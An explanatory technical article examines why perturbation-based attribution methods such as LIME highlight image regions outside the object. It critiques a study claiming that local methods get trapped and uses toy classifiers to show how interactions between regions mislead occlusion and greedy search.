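# Local traps in perturbation-based image attribution: why LIME and similar methods highlight regions outside the object

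## How masking methods assign importance, and what counts as a false positive

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", without explaining the scores. Attribution methods try to explain a score by giving each part of the picture a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to it. Masking methods, also known as perturbation-based methods, do this without access to the inside of the classifier. They hide parts of the picture, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the most widely used masking methods.

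These methods sometimes highlight regions where a person would not look. Pasvantis and Protopapadakis (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Explainability in Brain Tumor Datasets using Post-Heuristic Approaches*, trained networks to separate MRI scans with a brain tumour from scans without one, then ran LIME on scans from the tumour class. Some of the patches that LIME highlighted lay outside the brain. A patch in the black border around the head, for example, would contain no tissue.

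Pasvantis and Protopapadakis treated such patches as errors. They used an edge detector to outline the brain and set a patch's importance to zero if less than 80% of its pixels fell inside the outline. On 271 scans where they had marked the tumour by hand, LIME's top three patches covered 32.41% of the tumour on average before this correction and 50.28% after it. The corrected patches took up 26.49% of the brain, so they covered about twice as much tumour as a random choice of the same area would. The increase in coverage does not show that the border patches were errors, because removing one makes room for a patch inside the brain, which can raise coverage whether or not the network had responded to the border. Pasvantis and Protopapadakis did not check whether it had. LIME heatmaps are still used on brain scans, for example in *BrainFusionNet* by Ahad and colleagues (2026).

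### Regions, masks and fills

Masking methods usually begin by cutting the image *x* into *d* superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar pixels. LIME's software does this by default with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels close in both position and colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, got an average of about 60 superpixels per photograph.

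A mask *z* is a list of *d* digits, with 1 for each region that stays visible and 0 for each region to hide. Something has to go where the hidden regions were, and that is the fill *r*: black, grey, the region's mean colour, a blur. The masked image is then

$$x_z = x \odot B(z) + r \odot (1 - B(z)),$$

where *B(z)* copies each region's digit to all of its pixels and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The class score *f(x_z)* is the classifier's output for the class in question, usually a probability.

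The fill matters because most image classifiers cannot process an image with missing pixels. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that painting over a region is only a proxy for removing it. In its example, a photograph of a husky, changing the fill to solid black changed LIME's explanation even though the masks stayed the same. Attributions from any masking method are therefore relative to the fill used.

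### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one region at a time and leaves everything else in place. The attribution of region *j* is the drop in the class score:

$$a_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } j \text{ hidden}).$$

The procedure goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which tested whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings by sliding a grey square over test images and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". A later version, in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), records the drop as a fraction of the original score, adds it to every pixel under the square, and rescales the map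 so that it sums to one.

With 60 regions, occlusion takes 61 runs of the classifier. It measures the exact effect of removing each region on its own, but not the effect of removing several together.

### LIME

LIME hides many regions at once. With the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, it works like this:

1. Quickshift cuts the image into regions, and LIME prepares a fill in which each region has its own mean colour.
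2. LIME draws 1,000 random masks. In each mask, a fair coin decides for every region whether it stays visible.
3. The classifier scores the 1,000 masked images.
4. LIME gives each masked image a weight, which is smaller the more regions the mask hides.
5. LIME fits a linear model, the surrogate, that predicts the class score from the mask.
6. The display highlights the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

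Ribeiro and colleagues state the objective in general form. From a class *G* of simple models, LIME picks

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* matches the classifier *f* near the image, $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the image software this becomes a weighted ridge regression, that is, least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

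$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_{z_i}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

Here *n* is the number of masks, $z_{ij}$ is the digit for region *j* in mask *i*, and $\beta_j$ is the attribution of region *j*. The default penalty is λ = 1. The weight depends only on the share *t* of regions that the mask hides:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left( -\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2} \right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

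By this formula, a mask that hides a tenth of the regions has a weight of 0.98, one that hides half has 0.50, and one that hides nine tenths has 0.02. But coin flips hardly ever produce the extremes. With 60 regions, nearly all masks hide between a third and two thirds of them. The software therefore fits LIME's surrogate mostly to pictures with about half their content missing, which makes the method less local than its name suggests. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of visible regions at random, which yields more pictures that are almost intact, and they greyed out the rest.

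What does a coefficient mean? If every mask counts equally and the number of masks is very large, Garreau and Mardaoui show that

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big( \mathbb{E}[f(x_z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_z)] \big).$$

This equals the mean score with region *j* visible minus the mean score with it hidden, taken over random states of all the other regions. With only 1,000 masks, the estimate also carries sampling error. RISE, a related method (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), similarly defines a pixel's importance as the mean class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible.

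The surrogate has one coefficient per region and no terms for pairs, so it only adds up separate effects. When regions interact, the effect of one depends on which others are visible, and its coefficient can only be an average over those situations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

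### Greedy search

Greedy search builds a set of regions one at a time. Greedy insertion starts with every region hidden. At each step it tries each hidden region alongside those already visible and keeps the one that raises the class score most. It stops when the score passes a threshold or the set reaches a chosen size. Greedy deletion starts from the full image and repeatedly hides the region whose removal lowers the score most. Ordering 60 regions completely takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 trials. Neither version reverses a choice, so an early mistake stays in the set.

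The phrase "local trap" most obviously fits greedy deletion, which hides regions one at a time, but *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to LIME as well. LIME is not greedy, because it draws its masks without regard to any score and no choice depends on an earlier one. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper uses the word "greedy" only for an algorithm that chooses which explanations to show a user and for a competing method that removes features in turn. The word suits occlusion rankings better, since taking the top five regions from an occlusion map amounts to running the first step of greedy deletion and never measuring again.

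Two toy classifiers show why the distinction matters. One outputs 1 if regions A and B are both visible, the other outputs 1 if at least one of them is visible, and both output 0 otherwise. No other region affects either score. The LIME row is calculated from the formula above, assuming equal weights and unlimited masks.

| Procedure | A and B both needed | A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A and B each get 1 | A and B each get 0 |
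| LIME | A and B each get ½ | A and B each get ½ |
| Greedy insertion, first step | No region raises the score | A or B raises the score to 1 |
| Greedy deletion, first step | Hiding A or B lowers the score to 0 | No region lowers the score |

Occlusion and greedy deletion miss the evidence when either A or B is enough for the classifier, because removing one leaves the other. When the classifier needs both, adding either one alone does not raise the score, so greedy insertion may start with a patch of black border. LIME identifies A and B in both cases, but it gives identical explanations for two classifiers that work differently. If LIME highlights the border, the cause cannot be a bad first step, because LIME does not select regions one at a time.

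Ribeiro and colleagues found this difference in a text experiment. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to judge product reviews, using at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The method that removes words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect. LIME used 15,000 samples in this test, but the default for images is 1,000, so the result does not carry over directly to images.

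### Against the annotation and against the model

The highlighted border patch can be a "false positive" in two senses. It is a false positive against the annotation if it lies outside a radiologist's outline of the tumour, and a false positive against the model if the classifier does not use it for this prediction. Comparing the patch with the outline tests only for the first kind.

Suppose most of the tumour scans in the training data came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of the image, and the network learned to respond to that mark. A highlight on the corner is then a false positive against the annotation, but it correctly shows what the model responds to. Erasing it with a brain outline would hide a fault that a doctor needs to know about. If the corner is empty and has no influence on the score, the same highlight is a false positive against both the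 annotation and the model. A highlighted patch inside the tumour can also agree with the annotation but be a false positive against the model, if the network is responding to swollen tissue next to it.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a case like the scanner mark. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation clearly fails when scored against an outline of the animal, but the classifier did rely on the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

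If the fill is the region's mean colour, masking a perfectly uniform border patch changes no pixels, because a black patch is simply painted black. Occlusion therefore gives the patch a score of exactly zero. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME does the same for a linear classifier, with enough masks. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit, where a black region got a coefficient of zero under a black fill although the classifier had large coefficients there. If a border patch still ranks high, there are two likely explanations. The patch may not be perfectly uniform, because it contains a sliver of skull or some compression noise, or its rank may come from LIME's estimate rather than from the network. A score of zero does not show that the network ignores the border, because the network could rely on the border being black, and only a different fill would reveal that.

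Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use a stricter definition in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They count a highlighted feature as a false positive if it has no statistical connection with the class, even if the model uses it. They focus on suppressors, which are features that a model uses to cancel noise. Suppose one measurement is *x*₁ = *s* + *n*, a signal plus noise, and another is *x*₂ = *n*, the noise alone. The best estimate of the signal is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which gives both measurements equal weight although *x*₂ contains no information about *s*. In a medical scan, *x*₂ could be an area that records only background noise. Highlighting that area would mislead someone looking for the disease, but it would correctly show someone checking the model which features it uses.

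### How to measure agreement

Several measures compare an attribution with an annotation. Let *H* be the highlighted pixels and *O* the pixels of the annotated object. Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap O|}{|H \cup O|}.$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 to 1, and both missed and surplus area lower it. A highlight the same size as the tumour but half outside it scores ⅓. The tumour coverage that Pasvantis and Protopapadakis report is more lenient because it divides by *O* alone. Coverage rose to 63.84% with five patches instead of three, but the five patches filled 39.03% of the brain.

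The pointing game uses only the highest point of the attribution map, which counts as a hit if it lies on the annotated object. The score is the share of hits, averaged over object categories. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the test, also counted points within 15 pixels of the object as hits. It reported that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, so a method's hit rate should be compared with this baseline on the same images.

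*Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the single point with the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box, under the name of energy-based pointing game:

$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{\text{inside}} a}{\sum_{\text{inside}} a + \sum_{\text{outside}} a},$$

where *a* is the attribution of each pixel. According to the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), recent studies often use it to compare methods. An attribution spread evenly over the picture scores the object's share of the area, so large objects flatter every method, and *Score-CAM* left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame. LIME's coefficients can be negative, in which case the ratio is meaningful only over the positive ones.

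Deletion and insertion tests need no annotations. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed them because a human outline is a poor guide to what a classifier relies on. If a network recognises a car partly by the road, an attribution that correctly includes the road scores worse against an outline of the car. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, from highest to lowest, and plots the class score against the fraction removed. A small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test reveals pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. Both tests check a finished ranking, which distinguishes them from greedy search methods with similar names.

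Both tests depend on the fill. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because revealing an oval piece on a plain canvas can make the classifier confidently predict "balloon". *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays close to it, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far away. The paper also found that insertion favours attributions that are spread out and deletion favours sharp ones, so the two tests can rank the same pair of methods differently. The choice of fill is decisive for the brain scan, because replacing a black border patch with black leaves the score unchanged even if the network depends on that border.

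## The claim that local methods get trapped, and the study behind it

Xie and colleagues at the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology claim that LIME falls into local traps, and they propose a method to replace it. They make the argument in a short subsection of their literature review, titled "Trap problems for local methods". Their method, class association embedding (CAE), trains an image generator on the whole dataset and explains a prediction by comparing the picture with a counterfactual, an altered version that the classifier assigns to another class. They support the claim with a benchmark in which CAE beat LIME and eight other methods, and with one retinal scan on which LIME highlighted an area outside the tissue.

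### The diagnosis

The possible versions of an image can be pictured as points in a landscape, where the height is the classifier's probability for the original class and a border marks where the predicted class flips. Xie and colleagues argue that local methods start from the original image and search for the changes that lower this probability fastest, either by following gradients or by "greedy random walks". In a landscape with many peaks, the steepest way down may lead away from the border and end in a hollow without reaching it. The method then attributes the prediction to the features it changed along the way, although changing them does not alter the predicted class.

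Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a plane with contour lines. In the drawing, gradient methods and methods that make a single change start in a misleading direction. Methods that make several changes, including most counterfactual generators, get stuck in a local optimum. Some counterfactual methods avoid this by searching for "fault lines", meaning the combination of recognisable features that best pushes the image towards the border. According to Xie and colleagues, these methods do cross the border, but because they lack information about the whole landscape, they make many unnecessary changes and end up far from the nearest crossing. Each unnecessary change appears in the explanation as a false positive.

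The drawing is schematic. Xie and colleagues do not formally define a trap or map the landscape of any real classifier. Their description is also a poor fit for the methods they tested. LIME does not move through the landscape in steps, and neither does Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the activations and gradients of one layer of the network. A weaker version of the argument could still apply to gradient methods, since the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. This problem affects LIME less because its masks typically hide about half the picture, which is already a large change.

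Xie and colleagues cite, among other references, a study of hidden bias in a drug-screening dataset to support the claim that local methods can mislead. Hidden bias is a different fault. The wolf classifier that relied on snow had this fault, and LIME's highlight was accurate in that case.

### How class association embedding works

CAE splits each image into two codes. The class code *c* has eight numbers and should hold whatever separates the classes, such as a lesion. The individual code *s* should hold everything else, such as the shape of the skull. A decoder *G* turns a pair of codes into an image.

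The individual code has 256 × 64 × 64 numbers, about five times as many as a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. It therefore has ample room for the lesion too, and only the training can keep the lesion out. Each round of training works like this:

1. The encoder takes an image *x_A* from one class and an image *x_B* from another, and produces the codes (*c_A*, *s_A*) and (*c_B*, *s_B*).
2. The decoder swaps the class codes and generates *G(c_B, s_A)* and *G(c_A, s_B)*. The first should look like *x_A* moved into the other class.
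3. A second network, the discriminator, penalises generated images that look artificial or do not belong to their new class. If traces of a tumour remain in *s_A*, the generated image mixes features of both classes and is more likely to fail.
4. The encoder processes the generated images, and the decoder swaps the class codes back. The result should match the originals.

The encoder and decoder minimise a weighted sum of errors:

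$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{c} + \mathcal{L}_{s} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}.$$

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds an image from its own codes, and the next two measure how well the codes are preserved after a swap. The cycle term covers step 4, and the last two terms are the discriminator's penalties. The weights of 10 favour accurate reconstruction, because any unintended difference between the original and the generated image would later show up as attribution.

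To explain a prediction, CAE draws a straight line from the image's class code to the code of an image in the other class, and generates pictures along it:

$$x(t) = G\big((1-t)\,c_A + t\,c_B,\; s_A\big).$$

It can stop as soon as the classifier changes its answer. The saliency map is then

$$S = \sum_k w_k D_k,$$

where *D_k* is the difference between two successive pictures and the weight *w_k* is proportional to the change in the classifier's probability between them.

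Xie and colleagues also allow two shortcuts. CAE can skip the path and use *c_B* directly, and it can subtract the final picture from the original. With both shortcuts, the classifier affects the map only if it was used in training. Xie and colleagues mention that it can provide the class judgments in step 3, but their reported settings include a weight for training the discriminator's own class output on real images, which suggests that they used the discriminator instead.

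A straight line between two class codes need not produce the smallest change in the image, although Xie and colleagues describe the result as a nearly shortest path across the border. They checked that the classifier's probability changed steadily along a random line between two classes, without dips where a search could get stuck. They ran this check in CAE's code space, but the trap diagnosis is about masked images, and they did not examine how the probability varies among those.

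### The benchmark

The benchmark covers five datasets. One contains optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of healthy eyes and eyes with one of three diseases. OCT uses light to image the layers of the retina. Two contain brain MRI scans with and without tumours, one contains chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and one contains photographs of faces labelled male or female. For each dataset, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, as the classifier to explain.

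LIME was the only masking method among the nine baselines. Five others use gradients or the network's internal activations: Grad-CAM, FullGrad, two variants of FullGrad, and TS-CAM, which needed its own classifier. The remaining three, LAGAN, StylEx and ICAM-reg, generate counterfactuals. Xie and colleagues included neither occlusion nor a greedy search over regions, although the claim that local methods get trapped fits greedy search best. They do not report how many masks LIME used, how large its regions were, or what replaced the masked regions.

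They scored the maps with a deletion test. Starting from the highest-ranked pixel, they covered the image with 7 × 7 squares of random values and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct class. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{KN} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[ F(x_{i,0}) - F(x_{i,p}) \big],$$

where *K* is the number of images, *N* the number of squares, and *F(x_{i,p})* the probability for image *i* with *p* squares in place. Peak degradation is the largest average fall at any *p*. Higher is better for both.

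| Dataset | AOPC: LIME | AOPC: best other baseline | AOPC: CAE | Peak: LIME | Peak: best other baseline | Peak: CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | 0.513 | 0.500 (LAGAN) | 0.571 | 0.682 | 0.670 (ICAM-reg) | 0.708 |
| Brain Tumor1 | 0.046 | 0.105 (LAGAN) | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.153 (ICAM-reg) | 0.182 |
| Brain Tumor2 | 0.387 | 0.584 (StylEx) | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.673 (StylEx) | 0.689 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.695 | 0.912 (LAGAN) | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.963 (LAGAN) | 0.968 |
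| Faces | 0.261 | 0.274 (LAGAN) | 0.293 | 0.358 | 0.419 (ICAM-reg) | 0.422 |

CAE came first in every comparison, sometimes by very little. On chest X-rays it beat LAGAN by 0.005 in AOPC. Xie and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of images tested. They also did not test randomly placed squares, so the table does not show how much of each drop in the classifier's score comes from adding noise anywhere in the image.

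LIME was the best of the nine baselines on retinal OCT, the dataset Xie and colleagues use for their example of a trap. On Brain Tumor2, LIME's peak is almost as high as CAE's but its AOPC is much lower, which means that covering LIME's regions eventually lowered the probability nearly as far, but more slowly. A wrong region near the top of LIME's ranking could cause the slower drop, but so could the size of its regions. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same value, so the order of the squares within a region is arbitrary, whereas CAE ranks pixels individually.

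No method did well on Brain Tumor1. Even with CAE's ranking, the probability never fell by more than 0.182 on average. The network may have used evidence spread across the whole scan, or something that small squares of noise do not destroy. LIME's very low score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of a trap.

Xie and colleagues note that every baseline had a poor AOPC on at least two datasets, and suggest that the baselines were "easily trapped by the locally deceptive patterns" and produced numerous false positives. But AOPC does not measure false positives. They show example pictures with highlights outside the tissue, but do not report how many there were. They could have counted highlights outside the tumour on at least one dataset, because Brain Tumor2 comes from BraTS 2021, a public benchmark with tumour outlines.

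### The retinal scan

The example that Xie and colleagues present as a trap is an OCT scan with a lesion at the middle right. LIME highlighted a region at the top right, completely outside the tissue. They masked each area and ran the classifier again:

- Masking the off-tissue region lowered the class probability but did not change the predicted class.
- Masking the lesion lowered the probability sharply and changed the class.
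- Masking both lowered it about as much as masking the lesion alone.

Xie and colleagues think the small drop in score from hiding the off-tissue region explains how a greedy method gets trapped. However, greedy deletion would choose correctly here, because in their measurements hiding the lesion lowers the score most. Once the lesion is hidden, hiding the off-tissue region has almost no further effect. Greedy deletion could choose the off-tissue region first only if the segmentation had cut the lesion into several pieces, each with a small effect of its own, a case they did not test.

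LIME's behaviour has a simpler explanation than a failed search. Hiding the off-tissue region lowers the probability when the lesion is visible and does little when the lesion is hidden, so the region's average effect, which LIME's coefficient estimates, is positive. LIME highlights the region if that average is among the largest. The highlight is a false positive relative to the annotation but not relative to the model, because the classifier did respond when the region changed.

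It remains unclear what the classifier responded to. Xie and colleagues do not specify the fill for this example. If they used random values, as in the benchmark, they replaced a mostly dark area with bright speckle. The speckle may have lowered the probability even if the original pixels contributed nothing.

### Earlier and later papers from the group

The group had already proposed CAE in a 2023 preprint, *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues). They argued that existing methods are poor at extracting global knowledge about the task, and that imprecise saliency maps are one result. The 2024 paper starts from the same criticism when it argues that local methods get trapped.

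*A Weakly Supervised and Globally Explainable Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) later compared the areas that CAE marked with the tumour outlines in two datasets, BraTS 2020 and BraTS 2021. CAE's mean overlap (IoU) was 0.637 on BraTS 2020 and 0.579 on BraTS 2021, against 0.581 and 0.550 for TS-CAM, the best baseline. The paper repeats the claim about local traps but does not test LIME or occlusion, so its figures do not show how often masking methods highlight the wrong area.

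The additional tests are more informative because they change only how CAE gets from the tumour image to the normal one. In the full version, CAE groups similar class codes into nodes and connects nodes that share images. It then uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to choose a path through this network, and stops at the first image classified as normal.

| How CAE reaches the normal image | IoU, BraTS 2020 | IoU, BraTS 2021 |
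|---|---|---|
| Shortest route through the network | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Straight line to a reference image | 0.452 | 0.537 |
| Reference image's class code, no path | 0.405 | 0.516 |

These results support one part of the diagnosis, that a counterfactual can change more than it needs to. Using the reference image's code directly moves the picture well past the border, and the extra changes lower the overlap with the tumour. But the paper that sets out the trap diagnosis used procedures that match the two weaker versions, with either a straight line or no path. On BraTS 2020, the straight line scored below four of the five baselines, so training on the whole dataset did not by itself produce more accurate maps.

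The group has since extended the approach under the name class-association manifold learning, in *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), in *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models*, reported that eight numbers per image were enough to reproduce the decisions of medical classifiers with about a 1% to 3% loss in accuracy, and that experts in blind evaluations preferred the new explanations by a large margin. Neither result establishes which part of an image a classifier relied on. Experts may well prefer a highlight on the lesion even when the classifier used the border.

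All of these results come from the same group, led by Yunpeng Cai, and no independent replication has surfaced so far.

### Why better maps do not identify the cause

CAE differs from LIME in much more than how it searches. It learns from thousands of images, taking 2.6 to 18.7 hours to train per dataset in the benchmark, while LIME only queries the classifier about one picture. CAE also generates realistic replacements instead of painting over regions, and scores single pixels instead of whole regions. Any of these differences could explain CAE's higher scores. Testing whether local traps explain the gap would require a comparison that changes only the search and keeps the classifier, regions and fill the same.

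CAE's maps can also contain false positives. *GANterfactual* (2022) explains the problem for CycleGAN, the type of generator CAE builds on. A CycleGAN learns to turn images of one class into images of another. If the classifier were perfect, the result would be a good counterfactual, but a real classifier may not use every feature that distinguishes the classes. Suppose tumour scans usually show both a tumour and swelling around it, and the classifier responds only to the tumour. A generator trained on the labels will remove both, and the difference map will highlight both. The swelling is then a false positive because the classifier does not use it, even though a radiologist would find the map convincing. The generator may also learn to erase a scanner mark that appears mainly on tumour scans, whether or not the classifier uses it.

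Xie and colleagues have evidence that their generated images affect the classifier. When they swapped class codes between test images, the classifier assigned the intended new class in 88.8% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. For ICAM-reg, the most similar baseline, the range was 15.7% to 82.2%. This shows that some of the generated changes affect the classifier's output, but not that all of them do. In the example of the tumour and the swelling, the swap would succeed even though half of the map could be wrong.

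The deletion test is a partial safeguard because it runs on the classifier itself. CAE's high AOPC suggests that the pixels it ranks highest influence the prediction, though the reservation about random noise still applies. A more direct check would copy the generated changes into the original image one region at a time and measure the effect of each. Xie and colleagues do not report this test.

Other researchers have tried to tie the generator of medical counterfactuals more closely to the classifier. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, warn that many different changes to an image can produce the desired prediction, so a generator easily introduces irrelevant ones. The risk is greatest when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match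 how often it is right, so their method calibrates the classifier's uncertainty during training. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes a generator that the classifier guides throughout the creation of each retinal image. Experts could not tell its photographs of the back of the eye from real ones, but they recognised its OCT scans more often than chance. A generated scan that differs visibly from a real one may also differ from the original in places unrelated to the disease, and a difference map would highlight those places too.

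## Theory: when the score of a set of regions misleads one-at-a-time choices

Xie and colleagues explained local traps with a drawing of contour lines. Imaginary classifiers applied to an image with only three regions allow a more exact explanation, because there are eight possible masks and a reader can check every score by hand. In the examples below, A and B are the two halves of the object and C is a patch of background. Each letter equals 1 when its region is visible and 0 when the fill covers it.

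### A decoy in the background

Suppose a boat classifier gives a high score only when the whole boat is visible, but gives a weak score to open water on its own:

$$f = 0.9\,AB + 0.3\,C\,(1 - AB).$$

The first term contributes 0.9 when both halves of the boat are visible. The second contributes 0.3 when the water is visible and the boat is incomplete.

| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
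|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Greedy insertion adds C first, because C raises the score to 0.3 while A or B alone leaves it at 0. At the second step, adding either half of the boat does not raise the score above 0.3. The search therefore ends with a pair that contains the water and scores 0.3, although {A, B} scores 0.9. This is a local trap in the strict sense, because the best first step leads to a set far from the best one.

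Occlusion starts from the full image and correctly identifies A and B as the regions that matter. Hiding either one lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, and hiding C doesn't change it.

LIME's linear fit, again with unlimited and equally weighted masks, gives

$$\beta_A = \beta_B = \frac{0 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9}{4} - \frac{0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3}{4} = 0.375,$$

$$\beta_C = \frac{0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9}{4} - \frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9}{4} = 0.225.$$

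A display of two regions would show the boat, and a display of three would also highlight the water, even though hiding the water alone has no effect on the real picture. The water's coefficient is its average effect over the four states of A and B. The water adds 0.3 in the three states where the boat is incomplete and nothing in the fourth. LIME's default weights favour masks that hide less, which would move the coefficients to about 0.53 for each half of the boat and 0.14 for the water.

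Greedy deletion hides A first and then C, which brings the score to 0, so its top two regions include the water. This choice is correct for deletion, because hiding both halves of the boat would leave a score of 0.3. The best set depends on whether the aim is to preserve the prediction or to destroy it.

Real classifiers also respond, in incomplete pictures, to content that makes no difference in the complete picture. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measured this with ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs that shows the same object on different backgrounds. The experiment revealed two versions of a photograph in parallel and recorded the difference between their scores at each stage. If the complete versions scored almost the same, any difference along the way counted as "fragility". Revealing the pictures patch by patch, instead of fading them in from a blur, raised fragility more than fourfold,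 while the responses that agreed with the final difference barely changed. Decoys would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The experiment swapped whole backgrounds instead of single regions, and according to the paper, the measure cannot separate a genuine response from an artefact of unnatural, half-revealed images.

### Two halves that repeat each other

Now suppose that either half of the object is enough, and that the background adds a little:

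$$f = 0.9\,(A \text{ or } B) + 0.1\,C.$$

The full image scores 1. Hiding only A or only B, the two halves of the object, doesn't change the score, as with the earlier classifier that needed just one of them. Hiding C, the background, lowers the score by 0.1. Occlusion therefore gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, and ranks the background first. Greedy deletion also hides the background first. After two steps it has hidden the background and half of the object, and the image still scores 0.9. Hiding both halves of the object instead would have lowered the score to 0.1.

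*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, illustrated this problem as early as 2017 with a small network whose output levels off once the sum of two inputs reaches a limit. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output. The gradient is also zero there, so methods that use the gradient at the original image miss both inputs too. This example is the closest match to the misleading starting direction that Xie and colleagues drew for gradient methods.

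The linear fit ranks the object first, giving each half a weight of 0.45 and the background 0.1. Greedy insertion also starts correctly, choosing one half of the object for a score of 0.9. It then chooses the background, which adds 0.1, because the other half adds nothing. This pair scores 1, the highest possible score, so the search has not fallen into a trap. But compared with an outline of the object, the result contains one correct region and one false positive.

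Methods that search for the smallest region that preserves the prediction have a related weakness. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output. Extremal perturbation, one such smallest-region method, usually credited only one patch. Most other methods credited both, but the paper warns against treating this as success, since a method may also credit a feature that has no effect.

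The table summarises the results. Where A and B tie, it lists A.

| Procedure | Decoy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (A, B, C) | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Linear fit (A, B, C) | 0.375, 0.375, 0.225 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 |
| Greedy insertion, first two choices | C, then A | A, then C |
| Greedy deletion, first two choices | A, then C | C, then A |

### Which interaction misleads which procedure

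The difference between the two classifiers lies in how A and B interact. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, measure the interaction of two regions *i* and *j*, when a set *S* of other regions is already visible, as

$$\Gamma(i, j \mid S) = f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S).$$

Regions are complementary if Γ is positive, meaning they add more to the score together than separately, and redundant if Γ is negative. In the decoy example, A and B have an interaction of 0.9 with the background hidden and 0.6 with it visible. In the redundancy example, the interaction is −0.9.

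Complementary regions mislead greedy insertion, while redundant regions mislead occlusion and greedy deletion. The procedures differ because removing regions from the full image reverses the sign of the interaction between them. When two halves are redundant, revealing the second adds little to the score, but the score doesn't fall until both are hidden.

"Local trap" therefore covers several different failures. Greedy insertion can fail on an image that occlusion handles easily, and vice versa. A test of the claim that local methods get trapped must specify the method and the interaction between regions that is expected to make it fail.

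*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that a background fragment may also matter only together with a region of the object. The retinal scan that Xie and colleagues presented as a trap shows this pattern, since the off-tissue region had a clear effect only while the lesion was visible. This may simply be because the probability was already low without the lesion and had little room to fall.

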